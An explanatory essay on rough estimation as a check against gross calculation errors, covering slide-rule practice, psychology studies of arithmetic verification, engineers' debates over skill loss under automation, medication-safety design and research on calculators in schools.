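# Rough estimation as a check on calculations, and what happens to it when machines do the calculating

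## How a rough estimate checks a calculation

Rough estimation means working out approximately how large an answer should be, usually in the head and within a few seconds, without using the tool whose answer the estimate will check. A shopper who has put four items at about £10 each into a basket expects a bill near £40 and will question a total of £400. Comparing the rough estimate of £40 with the total before paying is a reasonableness check. It can catch only a gross error, meaning a result so far wrong that someone who knows the subject could notice without recalculating.

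Engineers, navigators and bookkeepers long did their arithmetic by hand, with printed tables or with a slide rule, and they needed a rough idea of the answer's size to do it properly. Electronic machines now do nearly all of that arithmetic. In *The Slide Rule*, Anderson, an engineer who learned the instrument in the years after Sputnik, dates the change to 1972, when Hewlett-Packard's HP-35 pocket calculator arrived, and believes that engineers then began to lose their working grasp of basic mathematics. That may be right, or people may still have the ability but have stopped using it, which would call for a different remedy.

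People often state estimates as orders of magnitude. A quantity's order of magnitude is its size to the nearest power of ten or, more loosely, its rough size. Cities of 900,000 and 1.2 million people both have an order of magnitude of one million, and a town of 11,000 is two orders smaller. Misplacing a decimal point by one place makes a result ten times too large or too small, which is why much of the writing on estimation is about decimal points.

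### The slide rule and the decimal point

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. On its two main scales, the distance from the left end to any number is proportional to that number's logarithm. Because log(xy) = log(x) + log(y), laying one length after the other gives the product. The scales run only once from 1 to 10, so 8.54, 85.4 and 0.854 share the same mark. Someone who multiplies 0.854 by 0.344 therefore reads only the digits 2, 9, 4, which could mean 29.4, 0.294 or 0.0294. To place the decimal point, the user rounds the factors to 0.9 and 0.3, gets 0.27, and writes down 0.294.

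*Placing the Decimal Point*, a slide-rule lesson in Navy-style training notes, taught the same routine. The student rounds 0.573 × 1.45 to 0.6 × 1½, expects an answer near 0.9, reads the digits 832 from the slide rule and writes 0.832. The true product is 0.831, but a rough estimate can't reveal an error that small.

Anderson counts placing the decimal point as a second check for errors. It could work as one because an estimate of 0.27 gives the size of the answer and also implies that the first digit should be about 2. A user who had misread the scale as 6, 2, 0 would find that neither 0.62 nor 0.062 was close to the estimate. A calculator places the decimal point itself, so someone who types 0.0344 instead of 0.344 sees a finished answer, 0.0294, without needing to make an estimate.

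Engineers who worked through the change from slide rules to calculators tend to recall estimation as part of using a slide rule. Ganssle, in *Guesstimating*, writes that the slide rule "FORCED us to estimate all answers", whereas a calculator lets its user accept any answer without a mental check. Silman (2018), in *Structural Design and Thinking in Approximations*, recalls that most of his fellow structural engineers estimated the answer before they touched the slide. He also says that no large-scale mistake could have got into the work, because its designers would have noticed it. That claim rests on one successful engineer's memory of his own training, so it should carry limited weight. Silman's firm was among the first to write its own structural programs, so he is not opposed to computers.

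Slide rule users had to place the decimal point themselves, but they could do so without any sense of the answer's size. *Slide Rule Decimal Point Location Methods* (Chamberlain, 1998) surveys dozens of ways to do this. The most common was a counting rule. The user counts the digits in front of the decimal point in each factor (for a small number such as 0.00623, the two zeros after the point count as −2), adds the counts, and subtracts 1 if the slide sticks out to the right. For 0.854 × 0.344, both counts are 0 and the slide sticks out to the left, so the answer has a count of 0 and must be 0.294, which the user finds without estimating. The U.S. Naval Institute's *fixing decimal point* (1924) describes a version for long chains of factors, in which the user keeps a tally while reading along the figures above and below the line. Some makers printed reminders of the rule on the instrument,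 and others sold cursors with a small dial for keeping count, or extra scales that showed the decimal point directly.

Few of these devices sold well. Chamberlain's impression is that most engineers who used a slide rule regularly relied on a glance at the problem or on rounding, and he quotes Pickworth's 1910 manual to much the same effect about practised users. So the old engineers' account holds with one amendment. The slide rule did not show where the decimal point went, and most experienced users chose to place it by estimating, though they had alternatives.

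### Three parts of the skill

Ganssle gives an example that requires no knowledge of engineering. He heard on public radio that a woman had swum the 110 miles from Havana to Key West in 24 hours, and he did not believe it.

To doubt the report, he first needed a reference value, which is a remembered typical figure to compare a result with. He used walking pace, knowing that a person has to walk briskly to keep up 4.5 miles per hour. A swimming fan could have used a better reference value, the men's world record for 1,500 metres, which is about fourteen and a half minutes, or a little under 4 miles per hour.

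He also had to combine rounded figures quickly. The radio gave a distance of 110 miles and a time of 24 hours, and neither is surprising until someone divides one by the other. A rough division is enough. 110 over 24 is a bit more than 100 over 25, so the swimmer would have averaged a bit more than 4 miles per hour for the whole 24 hours, and record-holders cannot sustain that speed for even a mile.

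Ganssle looked for an explanation for the disagreement, and wondered whether a current spun off from the Gulf Stream had carried the swimmer along. A current of 2 miles per hour would move her 48 miles in a day and leave 62 to swim, at about 2.6 miles per hour, which is no longer absurd. So a clash between a result and an estimate does not prove the result wrong. It means something is missing from one of them, and the person who notices has to find out which.

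If any of the three is missing, the report goes unchallenged. One listener doesn't know how fast people swim. Another knows but never does the division. A third does it and finds the speed odd, but assumes the radio station must have checked. An observer couldn't tell these listeners apart, but a table of typical speeds would help only the first.

The slide-rule literature also describes reference values, which sometimes made rounding unnecessary. Chamberlain repeats a textbook writer's example of an airplane speed that comes out as the digits 488. The user knows the speed is 488 miles per hour because most airplanes cannot stay in the air at 48.8 and do not fly at 4,880. Silman's account suggests that people learned what normal answers looked like by doing many calculations by hand. He designed concrete buildings with irregular columns by calculating different layouts by hand, and after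 enough of them he and his colleagues could guess the steel reinforcement fairly accurately before they began. If he is right, people lose this practice when a machine does the calculation, along with the practice in rounding they got from using a slide rule.

Researchers in mathematics education also distinguish the ability to check a result from the inclination to do so. *Number Sense in School Mathematics* (McIntosh, Reys and colleagues, 1997), a study that tested pupils in Australia, Sweden, Taiwan and the United States, defines number sense as an understanding of number together with the "ability and inclination" to use it. It describes a person with number sense as someone who expects results to make sense and goes back to the problem when one does not. Inclination is the harder of the two to measure, because asking pupils whether an answer is reasonable prompts them to check it.

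### How people sense that a sum is wrong

Psychologists have studied how people check arithmetic mostly through verification tasks, in which a person sees a completed sum and says as fast as possible whether it is true. People reject a false answer faster when it is further from the correct one. This is called the split effect, after the "split", or distance, between the two answers. *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification* illustrates it with 4 + 8 = 13, which people take longer to reject than 4 + 8 = 17.

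*When it hurts to be misled* (Zbrodoff and Logan, 2000) collects evidence that people checking a sum often judge the answer shown without working out the true one. Ashcraft and Stazyk had found in 1981 that people reject wildly wrong answers very quickly, apparently because the answers are implausible for numbers of that size. People also use cues unrelated to size. They quickly reject an answer that breaks the odd-even rule (two even numbers cannot add up to an odd one), but they are slower to reject a wrong answer that looks familiar, such as 3 + 4 = 12, which would be correct if the sign were a multiplication sign.

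Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems*, measured the split effect with harder sums, which participants compared with 100. When the true total was only 2 or 5 away from 100, people took 849 milliseconds on average and were right 83% of the time. When it was 11 or 15 away, they took 652 milliseconds and were right 97% of the time. At a distance of 21 or 25, they were only another 37 milliseconds faster and no more accurate. The researchers interpreted the large initial gain as a switch from exact calculation to approximation. Duverne and Lemaire (2004), in *Age-Related Differences in Arithmetic Problem-Verification Strategies*, tested 138 adults on problems like 271 + 182 < 458 and similarly interpreted the effect as evidence that people choose between a plausibility check and the full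 calculation.

Both studies infer the method from speed and accuracy, whereas Ganor-Stern (2018), in *Approximation processes in arithmetic in old adulthood*, asked participants how they reached their answers. The 44 participants, half in their twenties or just past thirty and half over 65, saw products such as 27 × 86 and decided whether the answer was larger or smaller than a comparison number, which differed from the correct answer by a factor of about two or about five. In 80% of trials, they reported rounding the numbers and multiplying. In another 16%, they reported no calculation, just a sense of how big the answer ought to be. Those who used both methods relied on this sense more when the comparison number was far off, and it was faster, taking 7.2 seconds compared with 9.8 for rounding and multiplying.

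In her study, though, the younger adults picked the wrong side 16.4% of the time when the comparison number was off by a factor of two, and still 12.3% of the time when it was off by a factor of five. Across the two age groups, the advantage of the far numbers was not statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict the split effect, because her "close" numbers were already much further out than the point at which Xiang and colleagues saw the benefit level off. But people can miss even a large error, because they first have to form a decent estimate, and multiplying two-digit numbers in the head is hard enough that many fail. Participants also made more errors when the comparison number was too high (15.5%) than when it was too low (8.4%).

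Seeing the machine's answer first may make estimating even harder. In Zbrodoff and Logan's experiment, 32 people saw sums such as 3 + 4 = 9 and had to give the correct total while ignoring the one shown. They were 56 milliseconds slower and made more mistakes when the answer shown was false than when it was true. The delay is tiny, and because the false answers were always off by 2, the experiment doesn't show how much a grossly wrong number would interfere. Still, the finding supports Silman's practice of making the estimate before getting the result.

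It is unclear whether rough estimation is a separate ability from exact calculation. If it is, people could lose one by neglect and keep the other. In *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic*, Yue, Guan and Wu (2025) found that 29 students were faster at approximate answers than at exact ones and that the two tasks drew on partly different areas of the brain, but they acknowledge earlier work that found no clear separation. In *That's not right!*, Gil Brandão (2023) found that children aged 5 to 8 with a sharper inborn sense of quantity were better at spotting wrong answers. A second experiment found no link between that sense and formal mathematics. Brain scans of students doing arithmetic seem unlikely to show whether the two abilities are separate in working engineers.

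A larger difference from the workplace is that participants in a verification task know that some of the answers are false, and their only job is to judge them. The split effect is therefore good evidence of how people recognise a bad number when they are looking for one, but very weak evidence of whether they would check without being asked.

### Terms for a missing or unused skill

Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, an engineer might be able to size a beam in her head at thirty but not at fifty, after two decades of using design software.

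People fail to form a skill when a machine does the work that would have taught it to them. Silman describes young engineers who ask how he spotted an error so quickly. If they could not have spotted it themselves, they may never have done the many pages of hand calculation that taught him, rather than having forgotten a skill they once had.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. It can affect even skilled people. Researchers can test for a missing skill by measuring unaided performance, or how well a person does the task without automated help, but an engineer with automation bias might pass such a test easily and still approve a beam ten times too heavy because the program produced it.

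## Four views of what automation does to the skill

Engineers and researchers disagree about whether people are losing the ability to estimate. Many senior engineers think they are, because software has taken away the work that taught it. Some of their younger colleagues doubt that the ability was ever widespread. Research on automation bias suggests that people can have the ability and still not use it. Specialists in medication safety prefer equipment that doesn't depend on it.

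### The skill is lost

In *Are We Relying Too Much on Computers?*, an editorial in the American engineering magazine STRUCTURE, Huston (2007) predicted that over-reliance on computers would lead to structures collapsing. He had programmed computers at university and used one every day, so he wasn't objecting to the machines themselves.

In many frames, the force in each beam or column depends on how stiff the others are, so the engineer has to guess the sizes before calculating the forces. By hand, the calculation took hours, days or weeks, and if it showed that a beam was too small, the engineer chose another size and started again. Huston thought his generation learned to guess well because a bad guess meant repeating this work, not because they were cleverer than the next generation. With modern software, changing a beam and rerunning the model takes almost no time, so, he argued, nobody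 is under any pressure to get better at guessing.

In *The New Structural Design Paradigm*, Hess (2006) thinks engineers lost control when they stopped setting up problems themselves, some time after they had handed the arithmetic to computers. He doesn't think early computers did any harm. In 1962 his employer needed to know whether the steel floors of some large storage tanks would survive if the centre sank about three feet further than the edge. No one could buy a program for that, so the engineer who understood the theory wrote one, had it punched onto cards, and then had to check the results thoroughly. Hess contrasts him with engineers who ask a mailing list where they can get software for whatever they have to design.

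White (2019), in *Technology is not a Substitute for Experience*, also suggests a later date than Anderson's 1972. White shares the worry that engineers "are losing, or may have lost, something", but he never used a slide rule. He entered college in the first year that students had to own a scientific calculator. Yet he describes seeing within seconds that something is wrong with a less experienced colleague's design. If his account is accurate, an engineer could still pick up the skill using a calculator instead of a slide rule.

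Huston supported his case with examination answers. He had graded candidates with at least four years of college and four of practice who had no idea how big a 30-foot girder of glued laminated timber should be. Some answered a 4 × 8, which is about 8 inches deep, and others said the largest girder in the table was too small. A rule of thumb Huston printed later that year puts a floor beam's depth in inches at three-quarters of its length in feet, or about 22 inches here. Candidates also calculated how far the beam would sag, and they didn't question answers as large as 72 inches or as small as 6 × 10⁻²¹ inches, which is millions of times smaller than a proton.

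In another question, candidates had to say whether there was a problem with the computer output for a two-storey frame. Fewer than 5% of more than 400 attempts reached the correct conclusion. Guessing would be right half the time, so the graders presumably wanted a sound reason too. Huston gives no scores from the 1960s to compare these results with.

In August 2007 Huston reported that the magazine had received about 30 letters in reply and that he had heard another 40 or so comments in person. About 5% of the letters (one or two) expressed mild opposition, 10% (three) came from professors who agreed with him, and 85% (about 25) came from practising engineers who also agreed. Readers chose whether to write, so the tally is a poor guide to what the whole profession thought. Many letters described designs spoiled by modelling errors, and in every case someone had caught the error before construction.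 If those people were about to retire, similar errors might not be caught in future.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* why retirement would matter. The paper is about the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. An operator who controls a plant by hand sees how it responds to each adjustment. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that people recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Automation takes away the opportunities to develop and practise it. Yet designers expect the operator to take over when the automatic system can't control the plant. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

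Bainbridge saw that the damage might take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If a plant automated in 1980 and kept its operators, then aged about 35, they would be rusty by 2000 but would still remember how the plant behaved. A manager looking for harm that year could find experienced people in the control room and conclude that automation had done no harm. The dates in structural engineering fit this pattern. Huston issued his warning 35 years after the pocket calculator arrived, because engineers of his generation were starting to retire.

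Reliable machines also make the loss harder to see. Bainbridge noted that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Prevatt (2026) argues similarly in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment* that an engineering firm may keep producing adequate drawings and calculations while its engineers understand less and less of them, and that the change becomes visible only across many projects and years.

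The view is hard to refute from everyday experience because its supporters expect the work to look fine for a long time. They need evidence of how people perform unaided. Bainbridge's argument draws on general findings about memory and on studies of plant operators, but it includes no such evidence for estimation.

It has nevertheless been very influential. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, and concluded that the problems she raised were still unresolved. Recent writers apply her argument to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never develop the skills they would need to oversee it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) calls this "never-skilling" and uses "deskilling" for the loss of skill in people who were once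 competent. Bainbridge expected both effects, with former manual operators losing their skill and their replacements failing to develop it.

### The skill was never common

In *Are Young Engineers Unprepared?*, Solomon (2010) argued that the picture of earlier engineers working everything out from first principles "must be a myth". He was then a young engineer at Silman's firm, writing years before Silman published his recollections. He pointed to graphic statics, a method of finding the forces in a truss by drawing. From the early 1900s or earlier until at least the 1970s, firms gave this work to technicians who were not engineers and only had to draw straight lines between dots. A supervising engineer checked the results, at least in theory. Solomon asked whether that was so different from a senior engineer today checking a junior colleague's computer model.

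He also wrote that people tend to remember the past as better than it was, and that successful engineers tend to think their own way into the profession was the best one. He added that every generation has good and bad engineers, and that only a few in any firm reach the top. This points to a flaw in the comparison, because engineers who write editorials late in their careers are mostly those who did well. When they compare themselves with the average examination candidate, they are comparing the best of one generation with the middle of another.

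Engineers made many mistakes before computers did their calculations. *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in *Invention & Technology*, reports that more than a century ago the editors of *Engineering News* were trying to find out why bridges and buildings failed, so others could learn from the errors. Stoll (2006), in *When Slide Rules Ruled*, agrees that competent slide-rule users estimated first and compared afterwards, and that this kept them close to the numbers. But he adds that their approximations could hide mistakes and lead to gross errors. Because engineers knew their calculations were imperfect, they made walls thicker and bridges stronger than necessary. A thick wall will often stand even if its designer made a mistake, so an engineer who remembered no disasters may still have made many errors.

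Nuttall (2007), in *The Future of the Profession Depends on You!*, reported a trial in which even experienced engineers looked unreliable. A committee asked practising engineers around the world to calculate the wind and earthquake forces on a plain one-storey box, 60 feet by 100 feet and 14 feet high. The engineers had between 5 and more than 40 years of experience, so the most experienced had started work before the pocket calculator existed. Their answers for the wind force ranged from 3.9 to 24.2 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), with the highest about six times the lowest.

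Engineers with up to four years of experience did the earthquake calculation, and their answers ranged from 0.54 to 979 kips. We can see from a rough estimate that the top figure is implausibly high. According to one of Huston's rules of thumb, the sideways force on a short building in a place with high earthquake risk is about 20% of the building's weight. A force of 979 kips would then mean a building weighing almost 5 million pounds, or about 800 pounds per square foot of floor, as much as a solid layer of concrete more than five feet thick.

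Nuttall blamed the building code, which he considered far too complicated, and engineers who used its simplified wind method got much more consistent answers. His trial also can't show what older engineers could once do, because by 2007 even the most experienced had worked alongside computers for decades, and some may have lost an ability they had in 1965.

Skeptics also question how far anyone should trust the old skill. Experience teaches what is normal within a certain range, and many quantities don't grow in proportion to size. If a beam's span doubles while its cross-section and the load on each foot stay the same, it will sag 16 times as far. If every dimension of a column doubles, its weight rises eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so its own weight stresses it twice as much. An engineer who has worked only with ordinary sizes may feel sure of a badly wrong guess about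 an unusual one.

After the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, a reporter quoted in Invention & Technology criticized its design. The engineers had gone from ordinary columns to enormous ones, he wrote, "and we apply the same rules". Stoll describes a related habit among slide-rule users, who replaced awkward relationships with straight-line ones because those were easier to calculate. A car designer might work out fuel consumption mainly from engine power and ignore how air resistance changes with speed. An estimate that leaves out the same effect as the calculation will agree with it, and both will be wrong. If only the calculation includes the effect, the estimate will produce a false alarm.

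Solomon, like Huston, did not measure the old engineers' skill, and his claim that it was a myth needs as much evidence as the claim that it has been lost.

### People have the skill but do not use it

Another explanation for the 72-inch sag in Huston's examination is that the candidates who wrote it down failed to compare it with a reference value. A 30-foot beam with that sag hangs six feet lower in the middle than at its ends, which people can recognize as wrong without an engineering degree. The candidates must therefore have had a good enough reference value to check against.

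People often don't compare a machine's answer with a rough estimate, and one reason is that they trust the machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The review also links complacency to attention, because people monitor an automated task less well when they have other tasks to do by hand at the same time.

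Checking less can seem sensible when errors are rare. If a program gets one result in 10,000 grossly wrong and a reasonableness check takes half a minute, someone who checked every result would spend about 83 hours for each error found. Skipping the checks looks foolish only when the bad result gets through.

Time pressure is another reason. ENR's *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002) reports on guidelines from the Institution of Structural Engineers in London, which had recognised that slow manual methods gave designers time to rethink their assumptions. With fast software, designers get that time only if they deliberately take it. Hanson, in *Blinded by the Byte*, adds that engineers under deadline pressure may postpone, cancel or ignore their quality checks. Both accounts agree with Huston that hand calculation was slow, but they value the slowness for the time it gave designers to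 reconsider their work, rather than for the training it provided over years. A firm could restore that time by changing its schedule.

Another concern is how machines display numbers. A slide rule gives about three digits, while a calculator may show ten. White points out that engineers start from loads that "may or may not be actual", so three decimal places in the result make no sense, but they make it easy to mistake precision for accuracy. Science Musings (1989), a newspaper-style column, made the same complaint and credited slide rules with forcing users to round off. Silman admits that computer results look so neat and orderly that an engineer can be tempted to trust them. Ganssle has similar trouble with spreadsheets, where the final figure depends on so many intermediate steps that it is hard to tell whether it is right, "so we assume it's right".

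This view also suggests another reading of senior engineers' stories. Silman and White both spot errors within seconds while reviewing someone else's work. A reviewer is looking for errors, whereas the young engineer who made the drawing was trying to finish it. Some of the difference between them may come from their tasks, and the young engineer might do much better reviewing a colleague's drawing.

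People can appear to be checking without doing so. Bainbridge mentions plants that made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, and notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same possibility with AI agents, whose users may keep reviewing and approving each action while paying only superficial attention to the details that need their judgment.

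Telling people to look for an error would test this view, because those who have the skill should then find it. Huston's two-storey frame question did this by telling candidates to judge the output, and almost all of them failed. So his examination results for the sagging beam support the idea of an unused skill, while those for the frame count against it. The frame was harder, though, and several of the seven checks in the graders' solution were full methods of analysis. But one check only compared the building's sideways movement with a rough figure, and candidates who were good at estimating could have used it.

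### The skill can be replaced

Medicine has gone furthest in designing safeguards that don't rely on human skill. *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error, recommended that hospitals rely less on memory and vigilance and more on simplification, standard procedures and forcing functions. A forcing function is a design feature that makes a wrong action impossible or blocks it until certain conditions hold.

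The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, ranks safeguards by how well they work. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* (2026) lists forcing functions first, such as a feeding syringe whose tip will not fit the tubing that leads into a vein. Other barriers and automation come next. Double-checks by a second person, warnings and checklists are in the middle. Training is near the bottom, and telling staff to be more careful is last. The reasoning is that safeguards are less reliable when they depend on people's attention, which varies from hour to hour.

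Supporters of this view can accept that skills are fading. ECRI says that staff may lose knowledge and skills they don't need in their routine work, and treats this as a reason not to depend on them. Huston would bring back the practice, but a hospital following the hierarchy would first try to redesign the task.

Sometimes choosing a rounder number prevents about as many errors as supplying a calculator. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* compared two doses of a drug for seizures, 18 and 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a child of 23 kilograms, the larger dose can be found by doubling 23 and adding a zero, which gives 460 milligrams. Fewer people can reliably work out the smaller dose, 18 × 23, in their heads. Without a calculator, participants were wrong by more than 10% in 9.3% of calculations at 18 milligrams per kilogram and in 0.33%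 at 20. With a calculator, the error rate at 18 fell to 0.66%.

In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, nurses prepared drugs during a simulated resuscitation of a child. They got 14 of 20 doses wrong with conventional methods, compared with none of 20 when an app did the calculation. The worst error was a dose more than 50 times too large. The conventional results also fit the view that the skill may never have been common, because trust in a computer can't explain why these nurses accepted the overdose. But they had all trained when calculators were common, so the trial can't show how nurses in 1960 would have done.

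Machines can also catch errors too small for a rough estimate to reveal. A dose 30% too high looks about right to someone estimating in round numbers, but an independent recalculation would flag it, and software can compare every dose with a set maximum. Ganssle wants engineers to keep estimating but concedes that guessing fails when nobody understands the whole system. He imagines programs that would make the rough estimate for the engineer, providing a cross-check like that in double-entry bookkeeping.

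The comparison with bookkeeping also shows a weakness. A bookkeeper records each transaction twice, as a debit and as a credit, and the totals have to match. This catches many slips without requiring any sense of what the amounts should be. But if an invoice for £40 says £400 and the bookkeeper enters £400 on both sides, the totals still match, whereas someone who knows that the item costs about £40 would notice the error.

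Bainbridge provides arguments for both sides. She wrote that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task". Supporters of replacement can reasonably conclude that organisations should stop assigning that task. But Bainbridge also asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working properly, and the same question applies to any second alarm added to check the first.

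Researchers have raised similar doubts about people checking AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can create a false sense of security. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, especially when the AI was better. In such cases, a person checking the AI's work could change a right answer to a wrong one.

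Few people in medicine want to remove human checks altogether, however. ECRI recommends layers of safeguards, with training and double-checks behind the physical barriers.

### Which views can be true together

Huston's and Solomon's claims conflict only if they apply to every engineer. If, for example, one engineer in five could once estimate well and one in ten can today, Huston would be right that the number has halved, and Solomon would be right that most engineers never had the skill. They also agree on a remedy. Huston asked readers to send him their rules of thumb so that he could collect and distribute them, and Solomon wrote that he "could not agree more" with the idea.

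Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge well only when they use it often. If so, an engineer who stops checking a program's results because she trusts it may eventually be unable to check them. One office could employ engineers at every stage of this decline, alongside younger colleagues who never learned to check.

Using software doesn't have to mean that engineers stop practicing estimation. In *More Agreement on the Value of Hand-Checks* (Modern Steel Construction, 2009), an engineer who graduated in 1970 wrote that hand calculation had given him a "feel for structures" and that analysis programs later reinforced it. This seems plausible, because someone who guesses before running a program can find out within seconds how good the guess was, and can do this many more times a day than an engineer with a slide rule could. But this helps only people who guess first, and Huston complains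 that the software no longer gives them a reason to.

The idea of replacing the skill is compatible with any account of what automation has done to people's abilities, but it conflicts with the other views over what to do next. It also depends on somebody having foreseen the error. A hospital can block a particular drug from being given by the wrong route because people already know how dangerous that mistake is. A maximum dose in software is also a reference value that someone had to know enough to set. So automatic limits reduce the number of people who need the skill, perhaps to very few, but not to zero.

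The hardest disagreement to resolve is over training. The 2010 review concluded that training can't prevent automation bias, while Hanson reports that students who learned how to evaluate results came much closer to practising engineers at picking the most reasonable answer. Both could be right, because training may make people better at checking without making them more inclined to do it, and Hanson's students knew they had to judge the answers.

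The table gives what each view, in its plain form, would lead someone to expect.

| View | Has estimation declined? | Did anyone notice the absurd number? | Which errors get caught? | Does training help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is lost | Yes, especially among people who trained with software | Veterans did; younger staff miss it even when they look for it | Fewer gross errors as veterans retire | Yes, if people keep practising by hand |
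| The skill was never common | Little, since most people were always poor at it | A few people did, in every generation | Familiar, roughly proportional ones | Years of hand calculation help little; teaching specific checks might do more |
| People have it but don't use it | Unaided performance has not; the habit of checking has | Few did unprompted; most would if told to look | Those that someone has the time and a reason to look for | Little; prompts, time and clearer displays help more |
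| The skill can be replaced | Perhaps, but it matters little | Often nobody did, so safety shouldn't depend on it | Limits and recalculation catch more than people do, including smaller errors | Less than redesigning the task |

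## Whether students and engineers estimate worse than they did

Huston and others think the skill has been lost. To test that claim, researchers would have to set people a task without a calculator or computer before the machines became common, then set the same task to similar people afterwards. Schools and structural engineering are good places to look, because engineers had analysis programs by the 1960s and pocket calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s. Researchers have done a great deal of testing in schools and some in engineering, but nearly all of it after the machines arrived.

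### Calculators in school

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review, covers 34 studies of students from elementary school to college. In a typical study, one or more classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons while a control group did not, and researchers tested both groups before and after. The calculator classes did better at computation, especially when they could use calculators in the final test. There was very little evidence that they understood the concepts better.

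The useful evidence on whether people have lost skill is how they perform without a calculator, because a good score with one is weak evidence of their own ability. Someone who multiplies 92 by 34 on a calculator and gets 3,128 may have no idea that the answer had to be near 3,000.

*The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance* (Boyle and Farreras, 2015) summarises the two best-known meta-analyses of calculator use. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary lessons, improved the average pupil's basic skills, including pencil-and-paper skills, in every grade except the fourth (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold pupils back. Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found gains in both routine operations and problem solving when pupils could use calculators in the test. When they couldn't,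 her results were mixed, but she found no sign of harm. Other meta-analyses, including Nikolaou's in 2001 and Tokpah's in 2008, also found that the effect depended on the pupils' age and the kind of test.

The exception for nine-year-olds may be real, since children of about that age are often still learning long multiplication and division. Or it may be chance, because anyone who looks at a dozen grades separately is fairly likely to find one that differs from the rest.

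These results are evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that children who use calculators stop being able to do arithmetic. They are much weaker evidence against Huston's version, because the main findings concern operations, problem solving and attitudes, and a pupil can improve at all of those without judging whether an answer is about the right size. The experiments also covered a period of schooling rather than decades of work. They compared children with others of their own generation, so they would not show whether everyone born after 1965 estimated worse than their parents.

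Ten arithmetic questions from a 1932 third-grade test seem to offer the longer comparison. In 1992 a Canadian named D'Amore gave them to ninth graders, and only 25% got all ten right. Standing gave the same questions to 75 students at a selective Canadian college in 2006, and 33% got all ten right. Boyle and Farreras then randomly assigned 200 American college students, most of them psychology majors, to answer the questions with or without a basic calculator. Of those without one, 33% had perfect scores, compared with 56% of those with one.

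None of these researchers had the eight-year-olds' scores from 1932, so nobody knows how many of the children got all ten questions right, and the college students' results don't establish a decline. A perfect score is also a harsh standard. Someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. The students without calculators averaged 8.5 out of 10, which sounds less alarming than a 67% failure rate.

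One of the questions gives some idea of whether students notice an answer of the wrong size. Students had to work out the cost of a 7-cent crayon for each child in two classrooms, one with 36 children and the other with 33. Seventy crayons at 7 cents would cost $4.90, so the exact answer, $4.83, looks right, while $48.30 would mean paying 70 cents a crayon. Students missed this question more than any other. Some misplaced the decimal point and handed in a total that was wrong by a factor of ten or more, even though they were adults with no time limit. Without a calculator, 38 of 97 students got the question wrong, and with one, 16 of 103 did, so the calculator seems to have prevented more errors than it caused.

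### Free use of calculators and mental arithmetic

The Calculator Aware Number project, which Shuard and colleagues described in 1991, went further than most classroom experiments by letting British primary school children use calculators whenever they liked. If constant access to a calculator stops children from learning mental arithmetic, these children should have been poor at it.

Ruthven, an education researcher, later compared how children near the end of primary school chose between mental, written and calculator methods. In his 1998 paper, pupils from schools that had taken part in the project were more inclined to work in their heads, and used more efficient methods when they did. Cambridge Mathematics' *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics teaching?* (2017), a research summary that draws on Ruthven's work, likewise concludes that children who have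 been free to use calculators since they were young don't seem to become dependent on them.

Other things the schools did probably explain this. Ruthven reports that project schools encouraged informal mental methods from early on, taught children to break numbers into convenient parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. In the other schools, mental arithmetic had mostly meant quick-fire questions, which children learned to answer at once or give up on, and teachers put most of their effort into written methods. Because the project changed both the teaching of mental arithmetic and access to calculators, its results can't separate the effects of the two. They do show that children who have calculators available can still become good at calculating without them.

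In its 2013 curriculum, England's government warned schools against using calculators as a substitute for written and mental arithmetic, and told them to introduce calculators only near the end of primary school. Boorman reviewed the research after this change in *Should primary school children be ‘calculator aware’ or ‘calculator beware’?* and found that it did not support politicians' fears about calculators. In the studies he covers, calculators could support and improve both mental and written methods.

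Researchers in Britain have also measured mental calculation twice, which is rare. A national strategy introduced in 1998 put mental calculation at the centre of primary mathematics. Researchers tested pupils at the end of primary school in 1999 and a later group in 2005, and the later group did better, both in their heads and when allowed to write things down. Calculators were hardly scarcer in 2005 than in 1999. The result makes it hard to believe that the mere presence of calculators weakens the skill, and what teachers spend time on seems to matter more. But six years is a short period, and mental calculation isn't the same as rough estimation.

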